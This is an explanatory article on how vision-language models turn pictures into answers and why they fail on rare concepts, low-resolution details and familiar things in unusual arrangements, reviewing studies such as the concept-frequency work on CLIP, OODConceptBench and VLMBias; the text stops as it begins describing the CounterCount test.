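# Where vision-language models fail: rare images, low resolution, and reasoning across pictures and text

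## How a vision-language model gets from a picture to an answer

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that takes pictures and text as input. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a book-length introduction, defines the term broadly enough to include models that produce text, scores or structured predictions. The two families that matter most here are answering models and matching models. Answering models write text about a picture, such as a description of a photograph, the contents of a receipt, or the solution to a geometry problem based on its diagram. Matching models only score how well a picture fits a caption. Both do well on common material but worse when the thing shown is rare or when few pixels cover the detail that matters. Answering models also have trouble with questions that require combining the picture with text. These failures mostly result from how the model processes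 the picture.

### From pixels to words

In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) describe a model that was given a photograph of Mukden Palace, a former imperial palace in the Chinese city of Shenyang, and asked, "In what country is this complex located?" The model replied "In Beijing". When they asked whether the building was Mukden Palace, it answered that it was the Forbidden City. Had the first reply been "China", a grader would have marked it correct even though the model had misidentified the palace.

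The model starts by resizing the photograph and cutting it into square patches. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examines a version of LLaVA, a widely studied open model from 2023, that divides the picture into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, 576 in all. Each patch is 14 pixels on a side and has three colour values per pixel, so it enters the model as 588 numbers.

A vision encoder then turns each patch into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The encoder is usually a transformer, the type of neural network that underlies language models. It adds a code for the patch's position to each vector and passes them all through a stack of layers. In every layer, each vector is updated with information from the others, an operation called attention. A vector that began by representing some yellow and brown pixels ends up representing, loosely speaking, "glazed tile, part of a large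 curved roof". LLaVA's encoder produces 576 of these vectors, each 1,024 numbers long.

The language model cannot use them yet, because its own vectors for words are 4,096 numbers long and follow a different code. A connecting layer does the translation. It is a small network whose outputs, the visual tokens, have the format of word vectors. LLaVA's connecting layer produces one visual token per patch. Other designs compress: Idefics2 squeezes 576 patch vectors into 64 visual tokens, and Qwen2.5-VL merges each block of four neighbours into one, which leaves 144. (In many newer models the number of visual tokens also depends on the size of the picture.)

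The question meanwhile goes through a tokenizer, which splits it into words and pieces of words, and a lookup table supplies a vector for each piece. The model lays the two lists end to end and processes them as a single sequence. Li, Tang and colleagues write the whole procedure as one formula:

VLM(x, σ) = LM(FLAT(CONN(ψ(x)), φ(σ)))

Here x is the picture, σ is the question, ψ is the vision encoder, and CONN is the connecting layer. φ turns the question into vectors, and FLAT joins the two lists. The language model, LM, computes a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the sequence, and runs the language model again until the answer is complete. In this basic design, only the vision encoder takes the picture as input, so the language model has no access to details that the encoder or the connecting layer drops.

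Training uses the same arrangement. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, describe the simplest recipe: give the model a picture with its caption and adjust the parameters so that each true caption token becomes more probable. The quantity to minimise is

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | y₍before t₎, x)

where yₜ is the caption token at position t and the sum runs over the caption. In that recipe only the connecting layer changes, while the encoder and the language model stay frozen. Larger projects go further. Qwen (2025), the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, trained only the connecting layer of its Qwen3-VL on about 67 billion tokens of data, and then all three parts together on roughly two trillion more.

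The loss L rewards the model for predicting the right word, regardless of how it does so. This is a weakness because a caption's earlier words partly predict its later ones. After "the Eiffel Tower in", for example, a language model can supply "Paris" without the photograph. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) point out in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* that the loss can therefore fall without any use of the image.

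Not every answering model has these parts. Some, including Llama 3.2, keep the visual vectors out of the sequence, and the language model accesses them through separate attention layers. Qwen3-VL adds visual tokens from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model with no encoder. It sends raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels through a single projection of 35 million parameters, while the larger Gemma 4 models use a 550-million-parameter encoder. Models without an encoder may still have an encoding step. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) argue that the early layers of these models do the encoding. They also note that most models still use the older design, with an encoder, a connecting layer and a language model.

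### Matching models

A matching model stops much earlier. The original is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built it from two encoders, one for pictures and one for text. Each encoder condenses its entire input into a single vector, and both vectors have the same length. The score for a picture vector u and a caption vector v is their cosine similarity,

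cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which equals 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they stand at right angles.

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million picture-caption pairs from the internet. Each training step compares every picture with every caption in a batch of N = 32,768 pairs. It then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the other N² − N combinations, which number more than a billion. For a photograph of a Chinese palace, nearly all the wrong captions in the batch will describe unrelated things such as buses, lasagne or dogs. Encoding "Chinese palace" is enough to rule out most of them, so the training puts much less pressure on the model to encode which Chinese palace it is.

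A trained matching model can sort pictures into categories without any examples of the task, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one caption per category from a template such as "A photo of a {label}", the text encoder turns each caption into a vector, and the model picks the category whose caption best fits the picture. It cannot pick a category the user didn't list. To get probabilities, the model multiplies the cosine similarities by a learned scale, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, and applies a softmax function, which turns the results into positive numbers that sum to one. Suppose a photograph of Mukden Palace scores 0.30 with "A photo of the Forbidden City" and 0.28 with "A photo of Mukden Palace". With the scale at 100, the scaled scores differ by 2, so the model favors the wrong palace by about seven to one (e² ≈ 7.4).

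"Zero-shot" is a weaker claim than it sounds. In older computer-vision research, the term referred to categories that a model had never seen. Radford and colleagues use it for datasets that the model did not train on. Even so, the 400 million training captions may well include many that mention the Forbidden City.

Answering models often use the picture half of a matching model as their vision encoder. LLaVA uses CLIP's, and Qwen3-VL starts from the *SigLIP 2* encoder, which Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) trained on a collection of ten billion web images with such reuse in mind. But an answering model may not share every failure of the matching model it builds on.

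Much of the research on rarity and resolution studied matching models, and its findings may not hold for answering models. The best-known study of rarity, *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024), covered 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators but no answering models. CLIP compresses the whole picture into one vector, whereas LLaVA passes 576 vectors to a language model that has also learned about palaces from text. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) found that answering models succeed at many visual tasks where CLIP fails, even with the same vision encoder and weights. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) argues that the language model can largely make up for poor visual features. *OpenVision* (2025) reports that the usual tests of matching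 models do not reliably predict how well an encoder will work inside an answering model.

Some weaknesses of matching models do carry over to answering models. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) produced failures in answering models built on CLIP by using pairs of pictures that CLIP's encoder barely separates. If the encoder gives two pictures nearly the same vectors, the language model has little information to tell them apart. A result from a matching model is therefore a good reason to run the same test on an answering model, but it is a poor substitute for that test.

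### Where information can go missing

The palace question could go wrong at several points, and the wrong answer looks much the same each time.

The model may never have learned what Mukden Palace looks like. Training data has a long tail, meaning a few concepts appear very often while many appear only a few times each. If the Forbidden City appears in thousands of captions and Mukden Palace in a few dozen, the model may encode a picture of Mukden Palace as the Forbidden City, and a sharper photograph would not correct the error.

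Alternatively, the model may have known enough, but resizing removed the evidence. Suppose an inscription over the gate names the palace, and the photograph is 4,032 pixels wide. Shrinking it to LLaVA's 336 pixels divides every length by twelve, so characters 60 pixels tall become 5 pixels tall, about a third the height of one patch. The connecting layer can also remove detail, particularly where it turns many patch vectors into few visual tokens. That loss is harder to identify because, as Li, Tang and colleagues acknowledge, a changed set of vectors may rearrange the visual information without losing any.

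Sometimes the detail survives all these steps and still has no effect on the answer. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, call this visual ignorance. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes it as a gap in usage, in which the information is present in the encoder but does not change the output. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a fact, such as the number of legs on an animal, from the model's internal vectors. If the probe finds the right number but the model writes the wrong one, the encoder is probably not the source of the error. However, the language model may still have been unable to use the fact, since the probe shows only that a classifier trained to extract it can do so.

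A model can also recognize what is in a picture and still answer a question about it incorrectly. Vo and colleagues showed a model a pale tussock moth, which is native to Asia and Europe. The model placed the insect's home on the East Coast of North America, yet confirmed when asked that it was a pale tussock moth. The model may have lacked the fact, or it may have stored the fact under the moth's name and failed to retrieve it from the picture. To find out which, they ask again with the name in the question. A correct answer then means that the model already had the fact. A model can similarly fail to combine a picture with the text supplied with it. For example, it may be able to describe a floor plan and restate the fire regulations printed underneath, but not work out which door violates them.

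One wrong answer may have more than one of these causes. Vo and colleagues call their categories operational, meaning that they label an error by the test the model failed, without claiming to have found its single true cause.

### Degradation and controlled pairs

To compare failures, researchers need a number. Degradation is a model's accuracy in the ordinary condition minus its accuracy in the hard condition, on the same task. For example:

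- Original photographs: 90 of 100 questions right, or 90%.
- The same photographs after shrinking: 72 of 100 right, or 72%, so the degradation is 18 percentage points.

The number means little without the accuracy it started from. A second model that drops from 60% to 55% degrades by only 5 points and is still the worse model in both conditions. Guessing also sets a floor: with four options to choose from, a model that scores 27% on the original photographs has almost no room to fall. (The floor can be higher still where the wording of the questions gives answers away, which a blind baseline, the score without the picture, can reveal.)

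In the example, the photographs and questions stayed the same and only the image size changed. Many published comparisons are less controlled. A researcher might collect a hundred questions about famous landmarks and a hundred about obscure ones, and report that accuracy is lower on the second set. But the obscure landmarks may also have worse photographs, or questions that ask for dates where the others ask for countries, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from obscurity.

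A controlled pair avoids this by changing one thing and holding everything else fixed. Zhou and colleagues use a picture of an ostrich and an edited copy in which the ostrich has three legs, both with the question "How many legs does this animal have?" If the model generally tends to answer "2", that tendency is present for both pictures and cancels out in the comparison. Pairs also show which answers changed, which an average does not. A drop of 18 points could mean that the model lost 18 correct answers per 100 questions, or that it lost 25 and gained 7.

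Researchers can change the question, as Vo and colleagues do when they add the name of the moth, or they can change the layout of the picture. Ge and colleagues score the same text with the real picture, with a copy whose patches are shuffled, and with a plain grey rectangle. Shuffling keeps every patch but destroys their arrangement, so the difference between the first two scores measures how much the arrangement affects the model's score.

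Changing only one thing is hard. Adding a third leg to a picture of an ostrich also makes the picture very unusual. A grey rectangle is unlike anything in the models' training data, so Ge and colleagues repeated part of their measurement with a different real picture instead. Rarity is the hardest to isolate, because no edit turns a photograph of the Forbidden City into an equally clear photograph of a less photographed palace with everything else unchanged. Researchers have to count how often each concept occurs in the training data and then address the competing explanations one at a time.

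## Rare concepts and the number of training examples

Web pictures come with captions but no list of everything they show. To count the training pictures that contain a night snake, a small North American snake, researchers have to search the captions, run the pictures through recognition software, or do both. Every method misses some pictures of the snake and counts some that don't show it.

### Counting a concept in web data

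Udandarao and colleagues first searched the training captions. They took 4,029 concepts from the category names, captions and prompts of 27 test sets, then built an index of the training captions that contain each word. For a concept of several words, the search keeps the captions that contain all of them. This method is fast but somewhat imprecise. For example, "Snake crossing the road at night" counts as a match for "night snake", but a caption that gives only the snake's Latin name doesn't. The search also misses every picture whose caption leaves the concept out.

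To catch concepts that appear in a picture but not in its caption, they ran the pictures through RAM++, a tagging model that takes a list of concepts and marks the ones it detects. A tagger can find the umbrella in a street scene captioned "Paris, 2014", but it also makes mistakes, probably more of them on rare things. The main count therefore includes a picture-caption pair for a concept only if the caption search and the tagger both find that concept. In 5% of the pairs in LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million, the two methods found no concepts in common. In YFCC-15M, which comes from the photo site Flickr, the figure was 36%.

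*The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (Parashar, Lin and colleagues, 2024) counts examples of a concept by searching captions, and uses language models to handle differences in wording. The researchers used ChatGPT to list common names for each concept, so that a search for tigers also finds "Panthera tigris". Llama 2 then compared each matching caption with a definition of the concept and removed false matches, such as tiger sharks and the golfer Tiger Woods. The researchers adjusted the definitions until more than 85% of the captions that passed were correct in a small sample they had checked. They could not measure the error rate across the whole dataset because it is unlabelled, and they acknowledge that captions leave out much of what a picture shows. Counts like these can separate a concept with thousands of examples from one with dozens, but they are too imprecise for a difference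 between 40 and 60 to mean much.

Both groups found a long tail of rare concepts. In the data that Udandarao and colleagues examined, more than two thirds of the concepts hardly occurred relative to the size of the datasets. The same concepts tended to be rare in all four datasets they compared, which were collected in different ways. The correlation in concept frequency between any two of these datasets was at least 0.63, and for one pair it was 0.97.

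Deliberate balancing has not removed the shortage of examples for rare concepts either. The training set for MetaCLIP, a matching model of the CLIP type, covers 500,000 search phrases, with at most 20,000 pictures for each. Parashar and colleagues found from the published statistics that over half the phrases had fewer than 50. The cap reduces the number of pictures of common concepts, but it can't add pictures of rare ones, such as poke bonnets, if the web doesn't have them.

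### How accuracy changes with frequency

Parashar and colleagues pointed out that CLIP models get 60% to 80% of pictures right on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, yet score below 10% on more than ten of those categories, including the night snake. The average can hide such failures because scoring zero on ten categories would lower it by only one point. In OpenCLIP models, which are open versions of CLIP with public training data, accuracy on a category rose with its estimated frequency in that data. CLIP and MetaCLIP, whose training data is private, did badly on much the same categories. LLaVA and GPT-4V, another 2023 model that answers questions about pictures, also failed to recognize a night snake, although a chosen example is weak evidence of how often such failures occur.

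Udandarao and colleagues measured the shape of the relationship. Their 10 CLIP models used five encoder designs and trained on four datasets, ranging from 3 million to 400 million pairs. The researchers tested them on 17 classification sets and on two retrieval sets, where the model has to find the caption that belongs to a picture or the reverse. They then grouped concepts of similar frequency, averaged the scores in each group, and plotted the averages against the logarithm of the frequency. The points fell close to a straight line:

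accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(f)

Here f is the concept frequency, a sets the height of the line, and b is the number of percentage points associated with each tenfold increase in examples. The pattern held for every combination of model and dataset they plotted. It also appeared in the 24 image generators, which they scored on picture quality.

As an illustration with invented numbers, let b be 10 points and suppose that a concept with 100 examples is at 30%:

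- 1,000 examples: 40%
- 10,000 examples: 50%
- 100,000 examples: 60%
- 1,000,000 examples: 70%

The gain of 40 points takes four tenfold steps, or 10,000 times as many examples. The researchers call this an exponential need for data. The trend can't continue forever, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, and some of their plots dip slightly among the most common concepts. If the formula also described what happens when someone adds data, 900 new pictures would take a concept from 100 examples to 1,000 and raise its accuracy by 10 points, but they would change almost nothing for a concept that already had a million.

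The "if" is needed because the line compares different concepts within one model. Nobody raised the frequency of a single concept. The model could do better on common concepts for some other reason, and the researchers tested two possible ones.

One possible explanation is that a concept with more training pictures is more likely to have some that closely resemble the test pictures. To test this, the group removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test sets from a training set of 200 million, and analysed a model trained on the remaining 150 million. Accuracy dropped substantially overall, but the log-linear trend remained.

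The other possible explanation is some peculiarity of web data, since all web datasets have similar tails of rare concepts. But the trend also appeared in models trained on SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million artificial pictures and captions with a different mix of concepts. It also held for counts based on captions alone or pictures alone, so it doesn't depend on what the tagger misses.

Neither control addresses the possibility that rare concepts are harder to tell apart. ImageNet contains several other snakes, and a night snake would be easy to confuse with them even if it were common. The same possibility applies to "Let It Wag!", the test set the group built from the 290 rarest concepts across its datasets. It has 130,000 pictures with labels checked by hand, and its concepts include eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet,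 by up to 20 points. The drop is striking because choosing among 290 categories should be easier than choosing among 1,000, but some of it may come from species with close lookalikes.

Larger models narrowed the gap. Among the high-capacity ones, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on "Let It Wag!". More data seems to help too. Parashar and colleagues report results for the same small OpenCLIP design trained on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B, which is about five times as large. With the larger dataset, accuracy rose from 55.2% to 61.0% on the rarest fifth of ImageNet categories and from 64.8% to 68.0% on the others. A strict log-linear law would predict equal gains, because every concept gets roughly five times the examples. The larger gain for rare categories suggests that the line flattens for common concepts.

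### OODConceptBench

*What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a newer and broader test called OODConceptBench. OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the data a model trained on. The test has 560 concept phrases in seven categories of 80, including cultural objects, fictional things, fine textures, and concepts that change over time. Two of the categories, environment and viewpoint, are more about familiar things in unfamiliar arrangements than about rare things. The pictures come from web search and image generators.

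A model recognizes a picture in this test if the similarity between the picture and its assigned phrase exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set separately for each model. They take 2,000 background pictures of handwritten digits, pets and everyday objects, and record each picture's highest similarity to any of the 553 phrases that still had pictures after filtering. The threshold is the 1,901st of these values in ascending order, so about 5% of background pictures would pass for at least one phrase. This makes models with different similarity scales comparable. Because the model doesn't have to pick the best phrase, it can "recognize" a picture even if it matches another phrase more strongly.

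There are two difficulty levels. L1 has 30,752 pictures, which remain after the researchers remove any that resemble common ImageNet categories or a bank of rarer ones. L2 is a subset of 14,285 that have a low similarity to their own phrase, below 0.3031, according to one of OpenAI's original CLIP models. The group tested 37 matching models released from 2021 to 2025, and all of them did worse on L2. The averages by release year were uneven:

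| Release year | Models | Recognized on L1 | Recognized on L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 | 61.6% | 22.8% |
| 2022 | 9 | 73.6% | 48.4% |
| 2023 | 16 | 62.9% | 41.1% |
| 2024 | 3 | 74.6% | 51.4% |
| 2025 | 4 | 72.5% | 52.4% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that later models are not necessarily better at recognizing such concepts. They also caution that the year groups differ in many ways, and those differences explain many of the results in the table. All five models from 2021 are versions of OpenAI's CLIP, and the researchers chose the L2 pictures because one of these models gave them low scores. That model's recognition threshold is 0.2949, just under the cutoff for L2, so it was bound to recognize nearly everything outside L2 and only the few L2 pictures that scored between the threshold and the cutoff. Its score fell from 60.5% to 15.0%. The apparent jump on L2 from 2021 to 2022 is therefore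 partly due to how the researchers built the test.

The average on L2 dropped in 2023 because of two very weak models from a project called DataComp, one of which recognized 0.5% of L2. Without them, the 2023 average is about 46%, close to the year before. The 2025 group consists of four versions of SigLIP 2. They scored 52.4% on L2, up from 44.9% for their direct predecessors, the SigLIP models of 2023, and improved in all seven categories. The most worrying trend in the data, a fall of 11.6 points on cultural objects in L1 between 2021 and 2025, looks like a difference between CLIP and the SigLIP family. Within the SigLIP family, the score on cultural objects rose.

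The bigger problem is that L2 may contain many mislabelled pictures. The researchers kept the ordinary errors of web search in their initial pool and relied on later filters to handle them. But if a search for a festival costume returns a picture of an unrelated parade, that picture will have a low similarity to its phrase, which is what qualifies it for L2. Web pictures make up 47.5% of L1 and 62.3% of L2, as we would expect if mislabelled pictures collected in L2. This isn't proof, because generated pictures may simply match their prompts better. All 37 models do worse on L2, but that doesn't show whether its labels are correct, since a good model should also give a wrong label a low score. Checking a few hundred L2 pictures by hand would help.

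Of the 553 phrases in L1, 519 also appear in L2, so the gap between the levels mostly reflects easier and harder pictures of the same concepts and does not measure rarity. OODConceptBench also does not count how often its phrases occur in any model's training data. It is better evidence that difficulty varies by kind of concept. Even on L1, the models recognized 84% of the fictional items on average but only 57% of the fine-grained ones.

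### Rare labels in answering models

Companies rarely publish the training data of their answering models, so outsiders can't count how often a concept appears in it. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues, April 2026) uses the frequency of each emotion word in Google Books as a stand-in. The team showed models 495 video clips, 45 for each of 11 emotions, and scored each emotion with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most clips of the emotion and seldom uses the label wrongly. F1 correlated with word frequency at 0.79 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.80 for the open model Qwen2.5-VL. Gemini scored 0.60 on happiness and 0.09 on helplessness.

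The correlation rests on only eleven data points, and the researchers call the book counts a non-causal proxy. Emotions with more common names may also be easier to see, since happiness usually comes with a smile while helplessness has no such obvious sign.

The errors run mostly in one direction. Qwen2.5-VL labelled 26 of the 45 contempt clips "neutral", but only one neutral clip "contempt". Agarwal and colleagues argue that if two emotions merely looked alike, the model would confuse them in both directions, so the one-sided pattern must come from a bias toward frequent labels. That is plausible, but a faint expression of contempt can easily pass for a blank face and the reverse is less likely, so the pattern could arise even if word frequency had no effect.

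### Seeing and naming

A model may fail on a rare category because its vision encoder doesn't separate the category from similar ones, or because the model fails to attach the right name even though the encoder separates the category well enough. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, June 2026) looked at both possibilities, using 1.01 million questions about 280,000 pictures.

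The first test used progressively narrower categories. Shown photographs of birds, the open model InternVL3 answered multiple-choice questions correctly 99.8% of the time for the class of animal, 90.8% for the genus and 61.2% for the species. The wrong options become more similar to the right one as the categories narrow, so in the species questions the model has to tell one albatross from another. The model was also poor at recognising some of the features that separate such birds. It identified eye colour in 85% of cases but tail shape in only 10%.

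To find out where the failure lies, the researchers compared the models' answers with those of a probe trained on the vision encoder's output. The results differ by subject:

| Model | Pictures | Multiple choice | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Remote sensing | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | Remote sensing | 71.3% | 96.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Skin conditions | 41.8% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | Skin conditions | 66.5% | 72.5% |
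| Qwen3-VL | Aircraft photographs | 92.3% | 55.7% |

The evidence for a naming failure is strong for remote sensing (pictures taken from above). For skin images, it is strong in LLaVA-1.5 but weak in Qwen3-VL, where the two scores differ by only six points. On ordinary photographs of aircraft, the model outscores the probe, which shows that the two scores measure different tasks. The probe has to choose among all the aircraft types in the set, while a multiple-choice question offers only a few. The probe also learns from labelled examples in the domain it is tested on, while the model gets none with its questions. A high probe score therefore shows that the information can be learned, but the model may never have had the chance to learn it.

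Yu and colleagues attribute the naming failures to a shortage of specialised concepts in the training data. They did not count those concepts, but they report that fine-tuning (further training) on specialised pictures improved the answers substantially. They also tested the commercial models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but probing requires access to a model's internal vectors, so the comparison between seeing and naming covers only open models, all of them older than the strongest models of late 2026.

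### Training without a concept

Correlations don't show whether missing examples cause the failure. In October 2026, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues tested this in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* by removing chosen concepts from the training data. They picked 15 common things with few synonyms, such as zebra, pizza, umbrella, violin and volcano. They then trained three versions of LLaVA-1.5, a model with about 7 billion parameters, and left five of the concepts out of each version's data.

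To remove a concept, the researchers deleted every pair whose caption contained its name or whose picture a CLIP model identified as a photo of it. They also replaced LLaVA's usual CLIP encoder, which has already learned from captions, with one trained only to sort ImageNet pictures into categories. All 15 concepts are ImageNet categories, so the new encoder could tell a zebra from other animals. The language model could answer questions about zebras in text. But the system had no training pictures of zebras paired with words about them.

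The full model named the concepts in 87.3% of test pictures, compared with 21.5% for the models trained without them. One of those models described a zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe". In much smaller models, built from GPT-2 and a small encoder and tested on five of the concepts, leaving the concepts out of training lowered the figure from 84.0% to 1.2%. A more elaborate connecting layer barely helped.

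The 21.5% may be too high, because filters can miss examples of a withheld concept. In an early run, the researchers removed "toothbrush" but overlooked "tooth brush". About 20 pairs got past the filter, and the model then recognized toothbrushes much more often. When the researchers applied a stricter image filter, detection of the withheld concepts fell by about half.

This is firmer evidence than a correlation, since the models differ only in their training pairs and the filtering removed at most 9% of the data, but it covers an extreme case. A rare concept on the web usually has a few dozen examples, and the toothbrush accident suggests that a few dozen can help a lot when the encoder and the language model have each learned the concept already. The night snake is a harder case, because the encoder may never have learned to distinguish it. Gideoni and colleagues draw a broader conclusion,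 that pictures and text carry different information and that their internal representations will stay misaligned however large models become. The experiment fits that view, but it fits equally well with the simpler view that a connecting layer needs training examples of what it translates.

### Retrieval and balanced training

The simplest remedy is REAL-Prompt, a method from Parashar and colleagues that replaces each category name with its most frequent synonym and leaves the model unchanged. They found that "ATM", for example, is ten times as frequent in LAION's captions as "cash machine", the name in ImageNet's list.

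A second method, REAL-Linear, retrieves pictures by searching the captions of the model's own training data for each concept and its synonyms. It ranks the matches by how close their captions are to the concept and keeps the same number for every concept, typically 500. It then trains a small classifier on the model's vectors for these pictures and adds this classifier's scores to those of the ordinary text-based classifier. The training took two minutes for ImageNet.

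The researchers tested both on a small OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-400M. The figures below are averages over nine test sets, where "rare" means the least frequent fifth of the categories in each set:

| Method | Common categories | Rare categories | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts | 65.7% | 52.5% | 13.2 points |
| Most frequent synonym | 67.8% | 56.9% | 10.9 points |
| Retrieved pictures | 72.5% | 56.0% | 16.5 points |

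Both methods help rare categories, but only the synonyms narrow the gap with common ones. Retrieval helps common categories about twice as much as rare ones, even though the number of pictures is balanced, possibly because the best 500 matches for a common concept are clean examples, while those for a rare one include nearly everything the search finds. On ImageNet alone, rare categories gain slightly more than common ones, 3.7 points against 3.0.

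Retrieval works even though the model had already trained on these pictures. The model must have picked up visual differences that the category names failed to draw out, much as the probes did in remote sensing. However, both methods need a list of categories in advance, and REAL-Linear produces a classifier, so neither applies directly to an answering model that has to name whatever appears in a photograph.

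For answering models, the more natural remedy is further training on balanced data. Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on about 1,500 clips with equal numbers for each emotion. Its average F1 rose from 0.245 to 0.315, and its F1 for helplessness rose from zero to 0.28. The fine-tuned model labelled about half of the helplessness clips correctly, but it overused the label, and four out of five uses were wrong. Its most common answer changed from "neutral" (190 of 495 predictions) to "helplessness" (about 117). Performance on disappointment got slightly worse. Because the comparison is with the model before any fine-tuning, some of the gain may come from training on this type of video rather than from the balance.

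Narrow training can reduce a model's general ability. Yu and colleagues report that mixing general and fine-grained examples in balanced proportions avoids this. Even after fine-tuning, vision-language models still perform well below specialised classifiers. On aircraft photographs, models fine-tuned to name the type in a short answer got 66.2% right, compared with 95.4% for the best specialised classifier. For dog breeds, the figures were 86.5% and 97.3%.

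## Familiar things in unfamiliar arrangements

Dogs are common in web pictures, but dogs with five legs, dogs sitting in treetops and dogs photographed from directly below are not. In each case, only the state, place or viewpoint is rare. A count of training examples, like the one for the night snake, would not reveal the problem because many captions mention dogs. Adding more pictures of dogs might not help either, since nearly all the dogs would have four legs.

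### How an expectation can decide the answer

A model can learn from text as well as pictures that dogs have four legs. It can then answer almost every question about how many legs a dog has without counting, so training does little to teach it to count them. In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can answer from such knowledge alone. They replaced ordinary pictures with visual noise and asked eight models common-sense questions about the missing scenes. The models still answered about 95% correctly on average.

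Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, describes what happens when the picture disagrees with the expectation:

odds after looking = odds before looking × L

Here the odds compare "five legs" with "four legs", and L is how many times likelier the visual evidence would be if the animal had five. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds before seeing the image are 1 to 10,000 and L is 1,000. The odds afterward are 1 to 10, so "four" is still more likely despite strong evidence for a fifth leg. If the vision encoder has lost the extra leg, L is close to 1 and the answer is again "four". Models don't carry out this calculation explicitly, but it shows why they can give the same wrong answer whether the encoder lost the extra leg or the prior odds outweighed the evidence for it.

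### A puma with five legs

The best-known test of this kind is VLMBias, which Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. It has 1,392 pictures of seven kinds of subject, including animals, logos and game boards. Most of the questions require the model to count.

One item starts with a side view of a puma, drawn by Google's image generator Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers had the generator add one leg, and checked by eye that the result had exactly five. They saved the picture at three sizes and asked three questions about it:

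- "How many legs does this animal have?" (correct answer: 5)
- "Count the legs of this animal." (correct answer: 5)
- "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" (correct answer: no)

For the two counting questions, "4" is treated as a biased answer because it matches the usual number. An answer of 3 or 6 is wrong but not biased. The questions don't use the word "puma", so any expectation about pumas has to come from the picture.

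A wrong answer about an altered animal means little unless the model can answer the same question about the unaltered one. The five models in the main test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all scored 100% on a sample of 66 unaltered pictures. This check shows that a model recognizes the subject, but a model can pass it without counting if it knows that pumas have four legs. A separate test is needed to show that the model can count to five.

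People must also be able to see the change. Vo, Dang and colleagues showed the animal pictures to 78 participants for a fixed time. With two seconds to look, participants answered 93.8% of the questions about altered animals correctly. With a fifth of a second, they answered only 50% correctly, and 34% of their answers were the usual number. People can therefore see the extra leg, but they also tend to miss it at a glance.

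Finally, the model should be able to describe the altered part when asked about it directly. VLMBias comes closest to testing this with its yes-or-no question. Across all seven subjects, the models answered it correctly for only 25.1% of altered pictures. In another test, the models had to say whether an original and an altered animal, shown side by side, had the same number of legs. They reported a difference in 11.8% of pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing. But both tests still show the whole animal, so what the models expect to see can affect their answers. A cleaner control would point to the extra leg and ask what it is.

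The averages for the five models on the counting questions (yes-or-no questions for the illusions) were:

| Subject | Change | Correct | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One leg added | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Logos | Stripes, circles or points added | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3% | 67.9% |
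| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | Correct answer reversed in half the pictures | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% | 43.5% |

Average accuracy was 17.05% overall and 11.4% without the illusions. The illusions raise the average because guessing alone gets half of them right and half of the pictures are unaltered. The game boards are a weaker test of expectation than the animals, because a model that had never heard of Go might still miscount the lines on a board with 18 instead of the usual 19. In the patterned grids, which the researchers invented, the expectation comes from the neighbouring cells rather than from knowledge of the world.

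Prompting the models to look more carefully barely helped. Telling them to ignore prior knowledge and rely on the picture raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 18.9%, and asking them to double-check their answers raised it to 19.8%. On the animals, asking them to locate each leg before counting raised accuracy from 2.1% to 2.8%. Removing the background from the pictures helped much more, raising average accuracy across the seven subjects to 38.1%.

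GPT-5, which the researchers tested later, scored 30.7% overall. Most of its lead came from the chess pieces, where it scored 84.7%, compared with 4.8% on the animals.

### Matched pairs and newer models

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that avoids some of these difficulties. It has 554 pairs of pictures. The pictures in each pair differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears or a car's wheels. Most of the counts are small, so counting should be easy. The questions are multiple-choice with four options, so guessing would score 25%.

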